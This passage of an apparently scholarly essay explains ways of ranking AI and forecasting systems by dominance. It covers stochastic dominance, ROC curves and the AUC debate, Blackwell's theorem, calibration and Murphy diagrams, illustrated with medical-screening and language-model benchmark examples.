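P dominates on x and y, but Q dominates on s and t. The two pairs of variables contain the same information, because x = 2s − t and y = t − s.

The change to s and t mixes the two dimensions, whereas rescaling keeps them separate. P's errors have the same sign and add up, while Q's have opposite signs and partly cancel. For any quantity ux + vy with positive u and v, P's error is u + v and Q's is 2|u − v|, so Q is closer whenever each weight is less than three times the other.

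Adding up error rates can't cause such a reversal, because rates are never negative and so can't cancel, but missed cases and false alarms can cancel in a count. Suppose one screening system misses nobody and raises five false alarms, while another misses six patients and raises six false alarms. For a doctor, the first system dominates the second. For a health office that only wants to know how many people have the disease, the second is better, because its errors cancel and its count is right, while the first system's count is five too high.

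Whether we start with x and y or with s and t, the other pair looks like an artificial mixture. For someone who starts with s and t, for example, x is 2s − t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that logic alone can't decide between the two pairs. Philosophers who want closeness to the truth to be objective have two main answers. Some hold that certain properties are more fundamental in nature and that developed science is our best guide to them. Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities, which removes the contradiction but makes it hard to compare theories built on different basic concepts.

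The choice is easier for evaluators, because they rank systems for a user and can measure errors in the quantities that user needs, whether or not those quantities are fundamental in nature. If each ward has its own beds and nurses, the hospital needs to know x and y, and P is the better forecast. Suppose instead that the wards share beds and nurses, and that each patient needs one hour of care a day in the first ward and two in the second. The hospital then needs to know the total number of beds, s, and the total hours of nursing, t, so Q is the better forecast.

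This answer would not have satisfied Popper, who wanted closeness to the truth to be independent of anyone's interests. It can also leave more forecasts incomparable when users care about different quantities. If some wards share nurses and others do not, all four quantities matter. P's errors are then (1, 1, 2, 3) and Q's are (2, 2, 0, 2), so the two forecasts are incomparable.

If every quantity ux + vy mattered, including those with negative weights, almost no two systems would be comparable. Q's errors always cancel completely on some such quantity, and to dominate Q, P would have to be exactly right on it too. P could therefore dominate Q only if its two errors were smaller than Q's and in the same ratio, for example (1, −1) against (2, −2). As with Popper's definition, someone has to shorten the list of quantities before dominance can usefully rank systems. It is best to do this before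 seeing the results, when nobody knows which system the choice will favour.

### Dimensions nobody measures

Even a list that fits the user's purpose can include only what somebody has measured. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, used the correlations between benchmarks to estimate how many independent dimensions a set of them covers. For twelve benchmarks, the estimate is 12 if they are all uncorrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. Twelve widely used benchmarks covered about 2.1 dimensions among 295 language models and 4.8 among the better half of those models. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks, including coding, writing and agent tasks, covered about 7.1 dimensions among 49 leading models.

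Wang then hid six of the twelve benchmarks at random, 500 times. The top model changed in 92% of the trials, and on average 2.8 of the top five models changed. These figures probably overstate the problem for dominance. The leading models had nearly equal average scores, so small changes could reorder them. Also, if one model leads another on every visible benchmark, no hidden benchmark can reverse that lead.

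The trials also don't account for skills that none of the twelve benchmarks tests, such as safety. Wang simulated such hidden skills and found a 38% to 49% chance that the top two models would change places if evaluators could measure everything. That range depends on assumptions about how many hidden skills there are and how much models differ on them, and the benchmark scores can't confirm those assumptions.

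Whether one system still dominates another once a hidden dimension is included depends on how that dimension correlates with the measured ones. If scores are normally distributed and a thirteenth benchmark is as strongly correlated with the twelve that Zhu analysed as they are with each other, a model that leads on all twelve will lead on the thirteenth about 97% of the time. The figure falls to 50% if the thirteenth is unrelated to the rest, and lower still if it measures an error that trades off against the others.

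## Stochastic dominance between distributions of error

Case-by-case dominance depends on which patients a system gets wrong. A buyer who cares only about how often a system goes wrong and how badly can ignore which score belongs to which patient and compare the distributions of the systems' scores. Economists developed *stochastic dominance* around 1970 to compare risky investments in this way.

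Suppose three systems, G, H and J, write reports on the scans of the same four patients, and specialists score each report from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| System | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| J | 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

No system dominates another patient by patient. J scores higher than G for the first three patients but lower for the fourth. But when each system's scores are sorted from worst to best, J's are 3, 7, 7 and 9 and G's are 2, 5, 5 and 8, so J's score is higher at every rank.

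### First-order dominance

One system *first-order dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach each quality threshold and more likely to reach at least one. For example, J scores 7 or more for three of the four patients, while G does so for only one.

Let F_X(t) be the share of system X's scores that are t or lower. X first-order dominates Y if F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t and F_X(t) < F_Y(t) for at least one. Equivalently, Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p and Q_X(p) > Q_Y(p) for some p, where the quantile Q_X(p) is the lowest score t for which F_X(t) ≥ p. If both systems have the same number of scores, this means sorting the two lists and comparing them place by place.

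X first-order dominates Y exactly when all evaluators who never prefer lower quality rate X at least as high as Y, and some rate it higher. If X is at least as likely as Y to reach each quality threshold, then any utility function that never falls as quality rises gives X at least as high an average. Conversely, an evaluator who cares only about reaching a given threshold ranks the systems by how often they reach it. If all such evaluators, one for each threshold, rate X at least as high as Y, then X is at least as likely to reach each threshold.

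Stochastic dominance ranks many more pairs than case-by-case dominance. If each answer is either right or wrong, the system with fewer errors always dominates, so all systems can be ranked by error rate, with ties. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would tie on the FinGREAT test, although neither dominates the other case by case.

Graded scores leave more pairs incomparable. If two systems' scores on n cases are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that one system first-order dominates the other in the sample is 2/(n + 1), compared with 2/2ⁿ for case-by-case dominance. These chances are 40% and 12.5% with four cases, and about 2% and practically zero with 100.

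### Second-order dominance

First-order dominance does not rank G and H, because H is ahead in the first and third places (4 against 2 and 6 against 5) and G in the second and fourth (5 against 4 and 8 against 6). Both average 5, but a cautious buyer would choose H because G wrote one very bad report.

*Second-order dominance* agrees with her. It adds up each system's scores from the worst upwards, and the dominant system's running total must be at least as high at every step and higher at one or more:

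| Number of worst scores added | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 26 |

H's total is never below G's, so H second-order dominates G. J does too, since first-order dominance implies second-order dominance.

In terms of quantiles, the integral of Q_X from 0 to p must be at least as large as the integral of Q_Y, for every p. Equivalently, the area under F_X up to any score t must be no larger than the area under F_Y. This area is the average shortfall below t, with scores of t or more having no shortfall. If t is 6, G falls short by 4, 1, 1 and 0 points, an average of 1.5, and H by 2, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 1.

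This form of dominance requires agreement among all evaluators who prefer higher quality and dislike risk. They value an extra point at least as much at a low score as at a high one. On a bounded scale, each of their utility functions amounts to a weighted sum of penalties for falling short of various targets. A system with a smaller average shortfall than another at every target therefore has at least as high an average utility for all of them.

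Comparing averages and standard deviations is no substitute for checking dominance. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, point out that subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, a common way to penalise risk, can contradict second-order dominance. For example, a system with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 6 is better than one that always scores 2. But its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1.7, so it gets only 1.3, while the worse system gets 2. Subtracting only the average shortfall below the mean avoids this problem, because the better system then gets 2.25.

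Second-order dominance also assumes that differences between scores are meaningful. Squaring every score keeps their order, so it preserves first-order dominance. But G's running totals become 4, 29, 54 and 118, and H's become 16, 32, 68 and 104, so H no longer has second-order dominance over G. Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) handles sets of metrics in which only some have meaningful differences.

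Neither order ranks H and J. J has the higher average, 6.5 to 5, and is ahead in three places out of four, but its worst score is 3 and H's is 4. An evaluator who worries only about reports scoring below 4 would choose H. Even with thousands of cases, one bad report could block dominance in the same way.

### Almost dominance and its threshold

*Almost stochastic dominance*, which Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002, tolerates small violations. It uses a *violation ratio* to measure how far X is from dominating Y. In the version that Nitsure and colleagues use for first-order dominance, the ratio is

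ε(X, Y) = ∫ (Q_Y − Q_X)₊² dp / ∫ (Q_Y − Q_X)² dp,

where the plus sign means that only the places where Y is ahead count. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. H is ahead of J by 1 in the first place, and J is ahead of H by 3, 1 and 3 in the others, so the ratio for J over H is 1/(1 + 9 + 1 + 9) = 0.05. The ratio for H over G is (1 + 4)/(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 0.5, which favours neither.

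X almost dominates Y if the ratio is no higher than a threshold the evaluator chooses. Nitsure and colleagues tried 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, and J almost dominates H at all three. The result can also depend on the formula. Leshno and Levy's original ratio uses plain differences instead of squares, which gives 1/8 for J over H, so J no longer almost dominates H at 0.08.

A more serious problem is that almost dominance need not be transitive. Take three systems with scores of (3, 6, 7), (1, 7, 8) and (2, 5, 9). The first is ahead of the second by 2 in one place and behind by 1 in two places, so its violation ratio, which uses squared differences, is 2/6, or one third. The second has the same ratio over the third, and the third over the first. At a threshold of 0.4, each therefore almost dominates the next in a cycle. Such cycles still exist at lower thresholds, but they are longer. The same construction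 gives a cycle of four systems at 0.25 and of 13 at 0.08.

Nitsure and colleagues also propose a version without a threshold, which ranks systems by their average violation ratio against all the others. The averages are 0.025 for J, 0.725 for H and 0.75 for G, which gives a total order. But H ranks ahead of G only because it does slightly better against J, and without J the two would tie.

### A test on language models

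In 2024 Nitsure and colleagues applied these methods to twelve language models, all now long out of date. The models answered 5,000 test instructions, and eight automatic metrics compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers converted each metric to a percentile among all the models' answers, then combined the eight percentiles into one score using a weighted geometric mean. This score fixes how the metrics trade off against each other before any test of dominance, so stochastic dominance determines only how to compare a model's good answers with its bad ones.

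Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats its rivals, but near last in the relative second-order ranking, which gives extra weight to the worst answers. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that win rates can hide risky models. The result supports that conclusion less than it appears to, because Flan-T5 was also near last in the first-order ranking, which gives the worst answers no special weight. Its answers may simply have been worse across most of the range.

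The second-order rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.7 to 0.75 with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments of the same answers, so they agreed on about 85% to 88% of the pairs of models. This somewhat supports the method, though ChatGPT's judgments are only a stand-in for human ones.

A second experiment measured toxic language in completions by five models. When only the completions were scored, the first-order and second-order methods gave the same ranking, with MPT 30B first, Falcon 40B fourth and the largest Llama 2 model last. Scoring the prompts as well moved Falcon up to second place, but the two methods still agreed with each other.

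The researchers made each pairwise test stricter because many pairs had to be tested at once. They then ranked the models by the number of tests each had won, a form of Borda count. The published result is therefore a total order, and the ranks alone don't show which pairs the tests left undecided.

### Several metrics without a composite score

Comparing the distribution of each metric separately would avoid the composite score but lose information about how errors combine. Suppose half of system K's reports are complete and free of invented findings, and the other half are incomplete and contain invented findings. Half of system L's reports are complete but contain invented findings, and the other half are incomplete but contain none. Both systems succeed half the time on each metric. A doctor who can use only flawless reports would choose K, while one who mainly wants to avoid reports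 with both flaws would choose L.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that keeps these combinations. X dominates Y if one can pair X's outputs with Y's so that, in every pair, X's output is at least as good on every metric. No such pairing exists for K and L in either direction, so they are incomparable.

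Under the definition by thresholds, however, K dominates L, because for any combination of qualities K is at least as likely as L to produce a report at least that good, and it is more likely to produce a flawless one. Yet the second doctor has good reason to prefer L. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) mentions a proof by Russell that, when outcomes are incomparable, the usual definition goes wrong in this way and needs revision.

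To allow for small violations, Rioux and colleagues use optimal transport, which pairs the values of two distributions to minimise the total difference between them. They calculate the smallest total amount by which X can fall behind Y under any pairing, then divide it by the smallest total when differences in both directions count. A ratio of 0 means that X dominates Y. With squared differences, the ratio is 0.5 both for K over L and for L over K.

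The ratio is hard to estimate from a sample. With d metrics and n outputs, the estimation error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so with eight metrics, halving it would take 256 times as many outputs. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours spreading each output over many partners. For a fixed penalty, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so four times as many outputs halve it. However, the penalty distorts the ratio, and evaluators have to choose the size of the penalty as well as a threshold.

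### When it matters who bears an error

Comparing distributions treats the cases as *exchangeable*, so swapping two patients' scores makes no difference. J then first-order dominates G. But suppose patients 3 and 4 are the ones over 60. J scores 7 and 3 on them and G scores 5 and 8, so G dominates J among older patients. Replacing G with J would improve the overall distribution but worsen it for patients over 60.

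Evaluators can deal with this by requiring dominance within every group that matters. As with error rates, smaller groups leave fewer pairs comparable. If every patient is a separate group, the result is case-by-case dominance again.

Exchangeability can also fail because harms accumulate. Ten false alarms for one patient over ten years may do more harm than one false alarm for each of ten patients. Scoring each patient's whole history instead of each scan would solve this.

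In ethics, the corresponding assumption is that it doesn't matter who is well off and who is badly off. The philosopher Caspar Hare defends such a view, "anonymous benevolence", in *The Limits of Kindness*. It requires people to prefer an outcome that is better for some positions and worse for none, whoever occupies them. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this rules out any partiality to friends and family. That objection has little force for a hospital, which should be impartial between patients anyway. But impartiality doesn't require a hospital to ignore that one group already receives worse care.

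### Hare's two boxes

A further difficulty arises when the outcomes themselves are incomparable. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers people who have no preference between two items, and still have none if one of the items comes with a small bonus. Suppose that a coin toss determines which item goes into which of two closed boxes, and that the right box also contains a dollar:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
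|---|---|---|
| Left box | first item | second item |
| Right box | second item and $1 | first item and $1 |

Each box has an even chance of containing either item, and the right box also contains a dollar. The right box is therefore better when the boxes are compared by their prospects, meaning the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but not when they are compared state by state. If the coin landed heads, the chooser has no preference between the first item and the second item with a dollar, and she has no preference between the boxes if it landed tails either. She therefore knows that she would have no preference if she could look inside.

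Evaluators can face the same conflict. Suppose that a specialist can't say whether missing a fracture is worse than inventing one, even if one of the two errors is slightly milder. System M misses a fracture in the first patient and invents one in the second. System N invents a fracture in the first patient and misses one in the second, but each error is slightly milder than M's error of the same kind. The systems are incomparable for each patient, but N's distribution of errors dominates M's.

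Hare leans towards comparing prospects. He argues that the dollar counts in favour of the right box and nothing counts in favour of the left. He also considers a single closed box that contains one of the two items. Anyone offered this box with or without a dollar should take it with the dollar, and the choice between two boxes has the same prospects.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, hold that a person may choose any option that is no worse than the alternatives in every state, so they allow either box. They answer Hare's first argument with a case in which a charity offers vouchers for a suit shop or a casual clothes shop:

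| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | casual voucher and a suit | suit voucher |
| Right box | suit voucher, a suit and $1 | casual voucher and $1 |

The chooser vastly prefers the casual voucher with a suit to everything else, so she should take the left box. Yet both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box has a dollar. Counting the items separately therefore wrongly favours the right box, for the same reason that separate metrics failed to distinguish K from L. This undermines Hare's argument but not stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes and does not favour the right box here.

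Bales and colleagues reply to Hare's second argument by changing the odds. If a die gives the first item a one-in-six chance of being in the single box, the chooser should still take the dollar. But if the die gives it a one-in-six chance of being in the right box of two, it has a five-in-six chance of being in the left box, and Hare's theory allows either choice. They find this sensitivity to the odds suspicious, but it seems reasonable to me, because someone unsure how the items compare may give up a dollar for a better chance of getting the first.

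Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend comparing prospects, as does *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). They reject the idea that people may always adopt the attitude they would have with full information. For example, someone choosing between a bonus if a coin lands heads and the same bonus if it lands tails knows that she would prefer one of them after seeing the coin, but she should be indifferent before.

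Their positive argument starts with outcomes that anyone can compare. Suppose that three states are equally likely and consider four gambles:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that the poison swaps places with a fruit in another state. Since the states are equally likely, a person should be indifferent to each swap, and therefore between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so that state can't affect the comparison. She should therefore be indifferent to whether she gets the apple in state 1 and the orange in state 2 or the other way round, even if she can't rank apples against oranges.

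The same reasoning applies to Hare's boxes. Swapping the left box's items between heads and tails doesn't change its value. After the swap, the right box is better by a dollar in both states, so the chooser should take it.

Tarsney and colleagues use a related case to argue against incomparability. Suppose that the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life improves slightly. In one lottery, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In another, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, but neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first. Anyone who accepts incomparable lives must either deny that the second lottery is better or accept that a lottery can be better even when none of its outcomes is.

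Tarsney and colleagues think the second option is more natural for those who accept incomparability. Francis and Gustafsson make it plausible with an example of two job offers. One pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. A person can reasonably prefer the first offer even if she can't rank it against either possible result of the second.

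The comparison of prospects seems right for most evaluations. The specialist can't rank a missed fracture against an invented one because she has no common scale for their harms. But M and N each make one error of each kind, and N's are milder, so N does less total harm on any scale that applies equally to both patients.

That last condition is the exchangeability of patients. Francis and Gustafsson's argument also depends on it if the states in their table stand for people, because each swap then gives the poison to someone else. If errors harm one patient more than the other, or if one patient already receives worse care, the evaluator may reject the swaps and leave M and N unranked.

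## Dominance across loss functions and decision problems

Stochastic dominance compares distributions of scores, so evaluators must first agree on how to score each output, but they may disagree about how bad a given error is. A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each possible gap between an output and the target. One system dominates another over a class of loss functions if its average loss is no higher under every function in the class and lower under at least one.

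### ROC curves

For a yes-or-no decision, a loss function sets only two penalties, one for a missed case and one for a false alarm. Many screening systems instead produce a risk score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm.

The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots a system's hit rate, the share of diseased patients it flags, against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The curve runs from the point where the system never raises an alarm to the point where it always does, and random guessing gives a diagonal line between them. One curve dominates another if its hit rate is at least as high at every false-alarm rate and higher at some.

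Two systems can be incomparable at their chosen thresholds but have comparable ROC curves. System A catches 96% of diseased patients with 12% false alarms, and B catches 94% with 8%. If B could catch 97% with 12% false alarms at a lower threshold, A's higher detection rate would have been due only to its more lenient threshold. Different thresholds may also explain why so few of the eye-screening systems in north-east London were comparable.

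Suppose instead that the two curves cross:

| False-alarm rate (%) | A's hit rate (%) | B's hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78 | 86 |
| 8 | 91 | 94 |
| 12 | 96 | 95 |
| 20 | 98 | 97 |

B's setting at 8% and A's at 12% have the same error rates as before, so A is still the better choice if one percentage point of missed cases is worse than two points of false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, A is better when one missed case is worse than 18 false alarms.

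If 10 of 1,000 patients have the condition, A is the better choice only when a missed case is worse than 198 false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed case as bad as 30 false alarms should therefore use A in the first population and B in the second.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the general formula. Two settings have the same expected cost when

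(H_A − H_B) / (F_A − F_B) = c_F(1 − p) / (c_M p),

where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, c_F the cost of a false alarm, c_M the cost of a missed case and p the share of patients with the disease. Here the left side is 2/4, so the choice flips when c_M/c_F = 2(1 − p)/p. The flip stays at this ratio even if the hospital can choose any setting in the table.

### The convex hull

On a ROC chart, the left side of the formula is the slope of the line between two settings. The *convex hull* is the highest boundary formed by joining all the available systems' settings with straight lines. A setting is best for some combination of costs and prevalence only if it lies on this boundary. In the example, the hull runs through B's settings at 4% and 8% and A's at 12% and 20%. System F, which was on the Pareto front but not best under any weighting, lies below the line from B to A.

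Provost and Fawcett prove that a hybrid of the systems on the hull does at least as well as the best available system, whatever the costs and the prevalence. The hybrid uses the best setting for each set of conditions, and it can reach points between two settings by assigning cases to them at random.

The random option is useful when capacity is limited. Suppose specialists can examine 185 of the 1,000 patients in the first population. At its 8% setting, B flags 166 patients and finds 94 of the 100 diseased ones. At its 12% setting, A flags 204, which is too many. Randomly assigning half the patients to each system flags 185 patients and finds 95 of the diseased ones, on average. This requires both systems, so a buyer who can afford only one still has to choose between them.

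Crossing curves are common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites an experiment in which one classifier dominated all the others on only one of ten datasets. He suggests that curves often cross because people usually compare systems of similar quality, such as successive versions of one classifier. Sampling error can also make two estimated curves cross. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) therefore adapts a test for first-order stochastic dominance to ROC curves.

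### The dispute over the area under the curve

When two ROC curves cross, many evaluators rank the systems by the area under each curve (AUC). The AUC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

If straight lines join the settings in the table, A has an AUC of 0.9564 and B has 0.9558, so A ranks first. But A's lead comes from false-alarm rates above 20%, which few hospitals would accept. Between 0% and 20%, B has the larger area.

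Hand treats this weakness as well known and raises a deeper objection. For any ratio between the two error costs, a user can find the threshold with the lowest expected cost, and can then take a weighted average of these lowest costs over many possible ratios. Hand shows that the AUC amounts to such an average, but with weights on the ratios that depend on the classifier's own scores.

In the example, raising the false alarm rate from 20% to 100% with A catches two more diseased patients and adds 720 false alarms, so this part of A's curve corresponds to a cost ratio of 360. With B, the same change catches three more patients, so the ratio is 240. About 72% of all patients have scores in this range, so A's AUC places that share of its weight on a ratio of 360, while B's places it on a ratio of 240. Yet the harm of a missed case depends on the disease and is the same whichever system misses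 it.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, these follow a symmetric curve that peaks where both errors are equally serious. With 10% of patients diseased, H is 0.49 for A and 0.55 for B, which reverses the ranking by AUC.

The default suits this example badly because it puts half its weight on cases where a missed disease is less serious than a false alarm. It puts under 1% on cases where a missed disease is more than 18 times as serious, which are the cases where A is the better system. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) objects that the measure imposes a guessed distribution of costs. Hand concedes that the default is partly arbitrary and advises evaluators who know more about the costs to use their own weights as well.

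Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend the AUC by dropping the assumption that users choose the best threshold. They suppose instead that the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, and that the relative importance of the two errors is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The expected loss is then 1/4 + (1 − AUC)/2 for every classifier, so a higher AUC always means a lower loss.

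This shows that the AUC can be consistent, but few hospitals choose thresholds at random, which would flag about half of all patients on average. Flach and colleagues reply that the best threshold in one dataset may not be the best in the next, which is true but doesn't make random thresholds realistic. Their stronger point is that Hand's objection doesn't affect the AUC as a measure of how well a system *orders* cases. A clinic that uses the scores to order a waiting list may have good reason to compare AUCs.

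For yes-or-no decisions, a rough range of costs is often more useful than any of these averages. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, negative cases are five times as common as positive ones, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed case costs $200 to $250. One classifier is best throughout that range, although its ideal threshold varies. Under a wider range of conditions, any of three classifiers could be best.

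### Blackwell's theorem

Users may have more than two options. A doctor, for example, can discharge a patient, repeat the scan in six months or refer them at once. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents his theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

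1. One can reproduce the outputs of system Y by adding random noise to those of system X, without knowing the true state. Y is then called a *garbling* of X.
2. Every strategy that is possible with Y is also possible with X.
3. Every user who makes the best use of the information expects to do at least as well with X as with Y, whatever the user's prior beliefs and loss function.

For example, suppose X catches 90% of diseased patients and flags 10% of healthy ones. Reversing each of its answers with probability 1/8 gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If Y has those rates, anyone with X can imitate Y and so has no reason to prefer Y.

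Conversely, if Y is not a garbling of X, some user must do better with Y. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by treating each strategy as a point in space. If a strategy possible with Y lies outside the set of strategies possible with X, a plane can separate it from that set. The plane's coefficients then define payoffs under which this strategy beats every strategy possible with X.

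Goela and Raginsky (2018), in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, connect the theorem to ROC curves. With two states, such as diseased and healthy, X dominates Y in Blackwell's sense exactly when X can achieve every pair of hit rate and false-alarm rate that Y can. If higher scores always mean higher risk and users may mix thresholds at random, this is the same as ROC dominance. The system with the dominant curve is therefore also at least as good for the doctor with three options. If the curves cross, each system is better for some users.

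### When users take probabilities at face value

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that Blackwell's guarantee holds only if users choose the best action given what they learn. Better information can harm someone who follows a fixed rule.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Another gives 0% on half of the days and 100% on the rest, but it rains on 30% of the "0%" days and 70% of the "100%" days. Rain would do 1 unit of damage to a farmer's unprotected crop, and protecting the crop costs 0.2 units a day. With the constant forecast, she protects it every day and pays 0.2 a day. If she believes the second forecaster, she pays 0.2 on the "100%" days and loses an average of 0.3 on the "0%" days, for an overall average of 0.25.

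The more informative forecasts thus leave her worse off because they are not *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities do not match how often it rains. If she knew that "0%" meant a 30% chance of rain, she would protect the crop every day and would not be worse off.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, compare such forecasters by the largest advantage one has over the other in any decision, assuming users take the probabilities at face value. They scale the payoffs so that a change in the weather alters the payoff of any action by at most 1. The constant forecaster's largest advantage is then 0.3 and the other's is 0.2, so neither dominates. When both forecasters are calibrated, one dominates in Blackwell's sense exactly when the other's largest advantage is zero.

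Feng and colleagues applied the measure to language models that forecast the weather and the price of Bitcoin. They argue that it reflects usefulness better than common accuracy scores do. But the largest advantage may occur in a decision nobody faces. The figure of 0.3 is for a user who should act on even a tiny chance of rain.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which studies medical judgments made with AI help, recalibrates people's stated beliefs before comparing them. It then evaluates how well the recalibrated beliefs support decisions at the thresholds that matter for treatment, without reducing the results to a single ranking. Recalibrating first suits users who will learn what each forecast means in practice, but the uncorrected comparison is more relevant for users who will take forecasts literally.

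### Consistent loss functions and Murphy diagrams

Forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of patients tomorrow, can miss by any amount, so many more loss functions are possible. Evaluators can narrow them down by stating whether the forecast should be, for example, the mean or the median. Suppose a ward has 4 patients on two days out of three and 10 on the third. Always forecasting the mean, 6, gives the lowest average squared error, while always forecasting the median, 4, gives the lowest average absolute error.

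A loss function is *consistent* for the mean if forecasting the mean always gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error is one of infinitely many such functions. For a forecast x and an outcome y, they all have the form

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function, one whose slope never falls. Squared error results from φ(t) = t². Other choices penalise overestimates more than underestimates, or the reverse, but still reward an honest forecast of the mean.

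*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that every loss function consistent for the mean is a weighted combination of simple ones. For a threshold θ, the simple loss is |y − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome y, and zero otherwise. It measures the regret of an investor who can pay θ for an uncertain return y and does so whenever the forecast is above θ. If one forecast's average simple loss is no higher than another's at every threshold, it is no worse under any of these loss functions.

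A *Murphy diagram* plots these average losses against the threshold. One forecast dominates another if its curve is never higher and is lower somewhere. The area under the curve is half the mean squared error, so a ranking by squared error gives all thresholds equal weight.

### Why partly wrong forecasts lose the agreement

Suppose that a clinic has 10 extra patients on quiet days and 30 on busy days, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. It can hire another doctor for the day at a cost equal to the fees from θ patients. A constant forecast is always 20. A correct calendar forecast is 10 on quiet days and 30 on busy ones. A faulty calendar forecast is 10 on quiet days but 40 on busy ones. The table shows the clinic's average loss per day, measured in patients' fees, if it hires the doctor whenever the forecast is above θ:

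| Cost of the doctor (θ) | Constant forecast | Correct calendar forecast | Faulty calendar forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The correct calendar forecast dominates the constant one because it contains more information, and correct information can't make the clinic's decisions worse on average. The faulty forecast contains the same information as the correct one, but it leads the clinic to hire a doctor on busy days when the doctor costs 35 and only 30 patients come. The constant forecast avoids that mistake, although it is further from the truth on quiet days and no closer on busy ones.

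Squared error ranks the faulty forecast above the constant one, with average losses of 50 and 100 respectively. A consistent loss function that puts most of its weight on thresholds between 30 and 40 ranks the constant forecast higher. Both functions would rank the correct forecast above the constant one.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves a general version of this result. If three conditions hold, two forecasts that squared error ranks in one order have the same order under every loss function that is consistent for the mean:

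- one forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more;
- any models they use have the correct form;
- the models' parameters contain no estimation error.

If any of these conditions fails, the order can depend on the loss function. The faulty calendar forecast violates the second. To test the third, Patton simulated a series in which each value depended on the previous five. One model used all five values and another used only the two most recent, and both estimated their parameters from 36 observations. The complete model did better under squared error, but the simpler one did better under loss functions that differed enough from squared error, because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

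The order can change even when both forecasters use their information perfectly. In another of Patton's examples, local conditions raise or lower an outcome by 1 with equal probability, and a crisis, which has a 5% chance of occurring, lowers it by 5. One forecaster knows the local conditions and the other knows whether a crisis is coming. At a threshold of 0.5, knowing the local conditions is worth 0.125 more on average, because the crisis forecaster would never advise investing. At a threshold of −3, knowing about the crisis is worth 0.1 more, because local conditions alone can't change the decision.

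Patton also compared forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. The Federal Reserve's staff had the lowest average squared error, followed by a survey of professional forecasters and then a survey of consumers. The order changed under loss functions that penalised overestimates or underestimates more heavily. However, none of the differences in average loss was statistically significant, so the change is weak evidence that the true order depends on the loss function. Patton also compared two individual forecasters, and the same one did better under every loss function tried.

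Forecasts do not always have to be ideal for every consistent loss function to rank them the same way. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) considers forecasts of shares that add up to a whole, such as the market shares of several firms. For one kind of average of such shares, every consistent loss function gives the same ranking, however bad the forecasts are. Few forecasters can rely on this result, because the ordinary mean has many consistent loss functions.

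Patton advises anyone who requests forecasts to announce the exact loss function in advance. That is good advice when one user will act on the forecasts and knows how harmful each kind of error would be. A weather service or a model developer has many users with different thresholds. In those cases a Murphy diagram is more useful because it shows which users each forecast would serve better.

### How often forecasts dominate in practice

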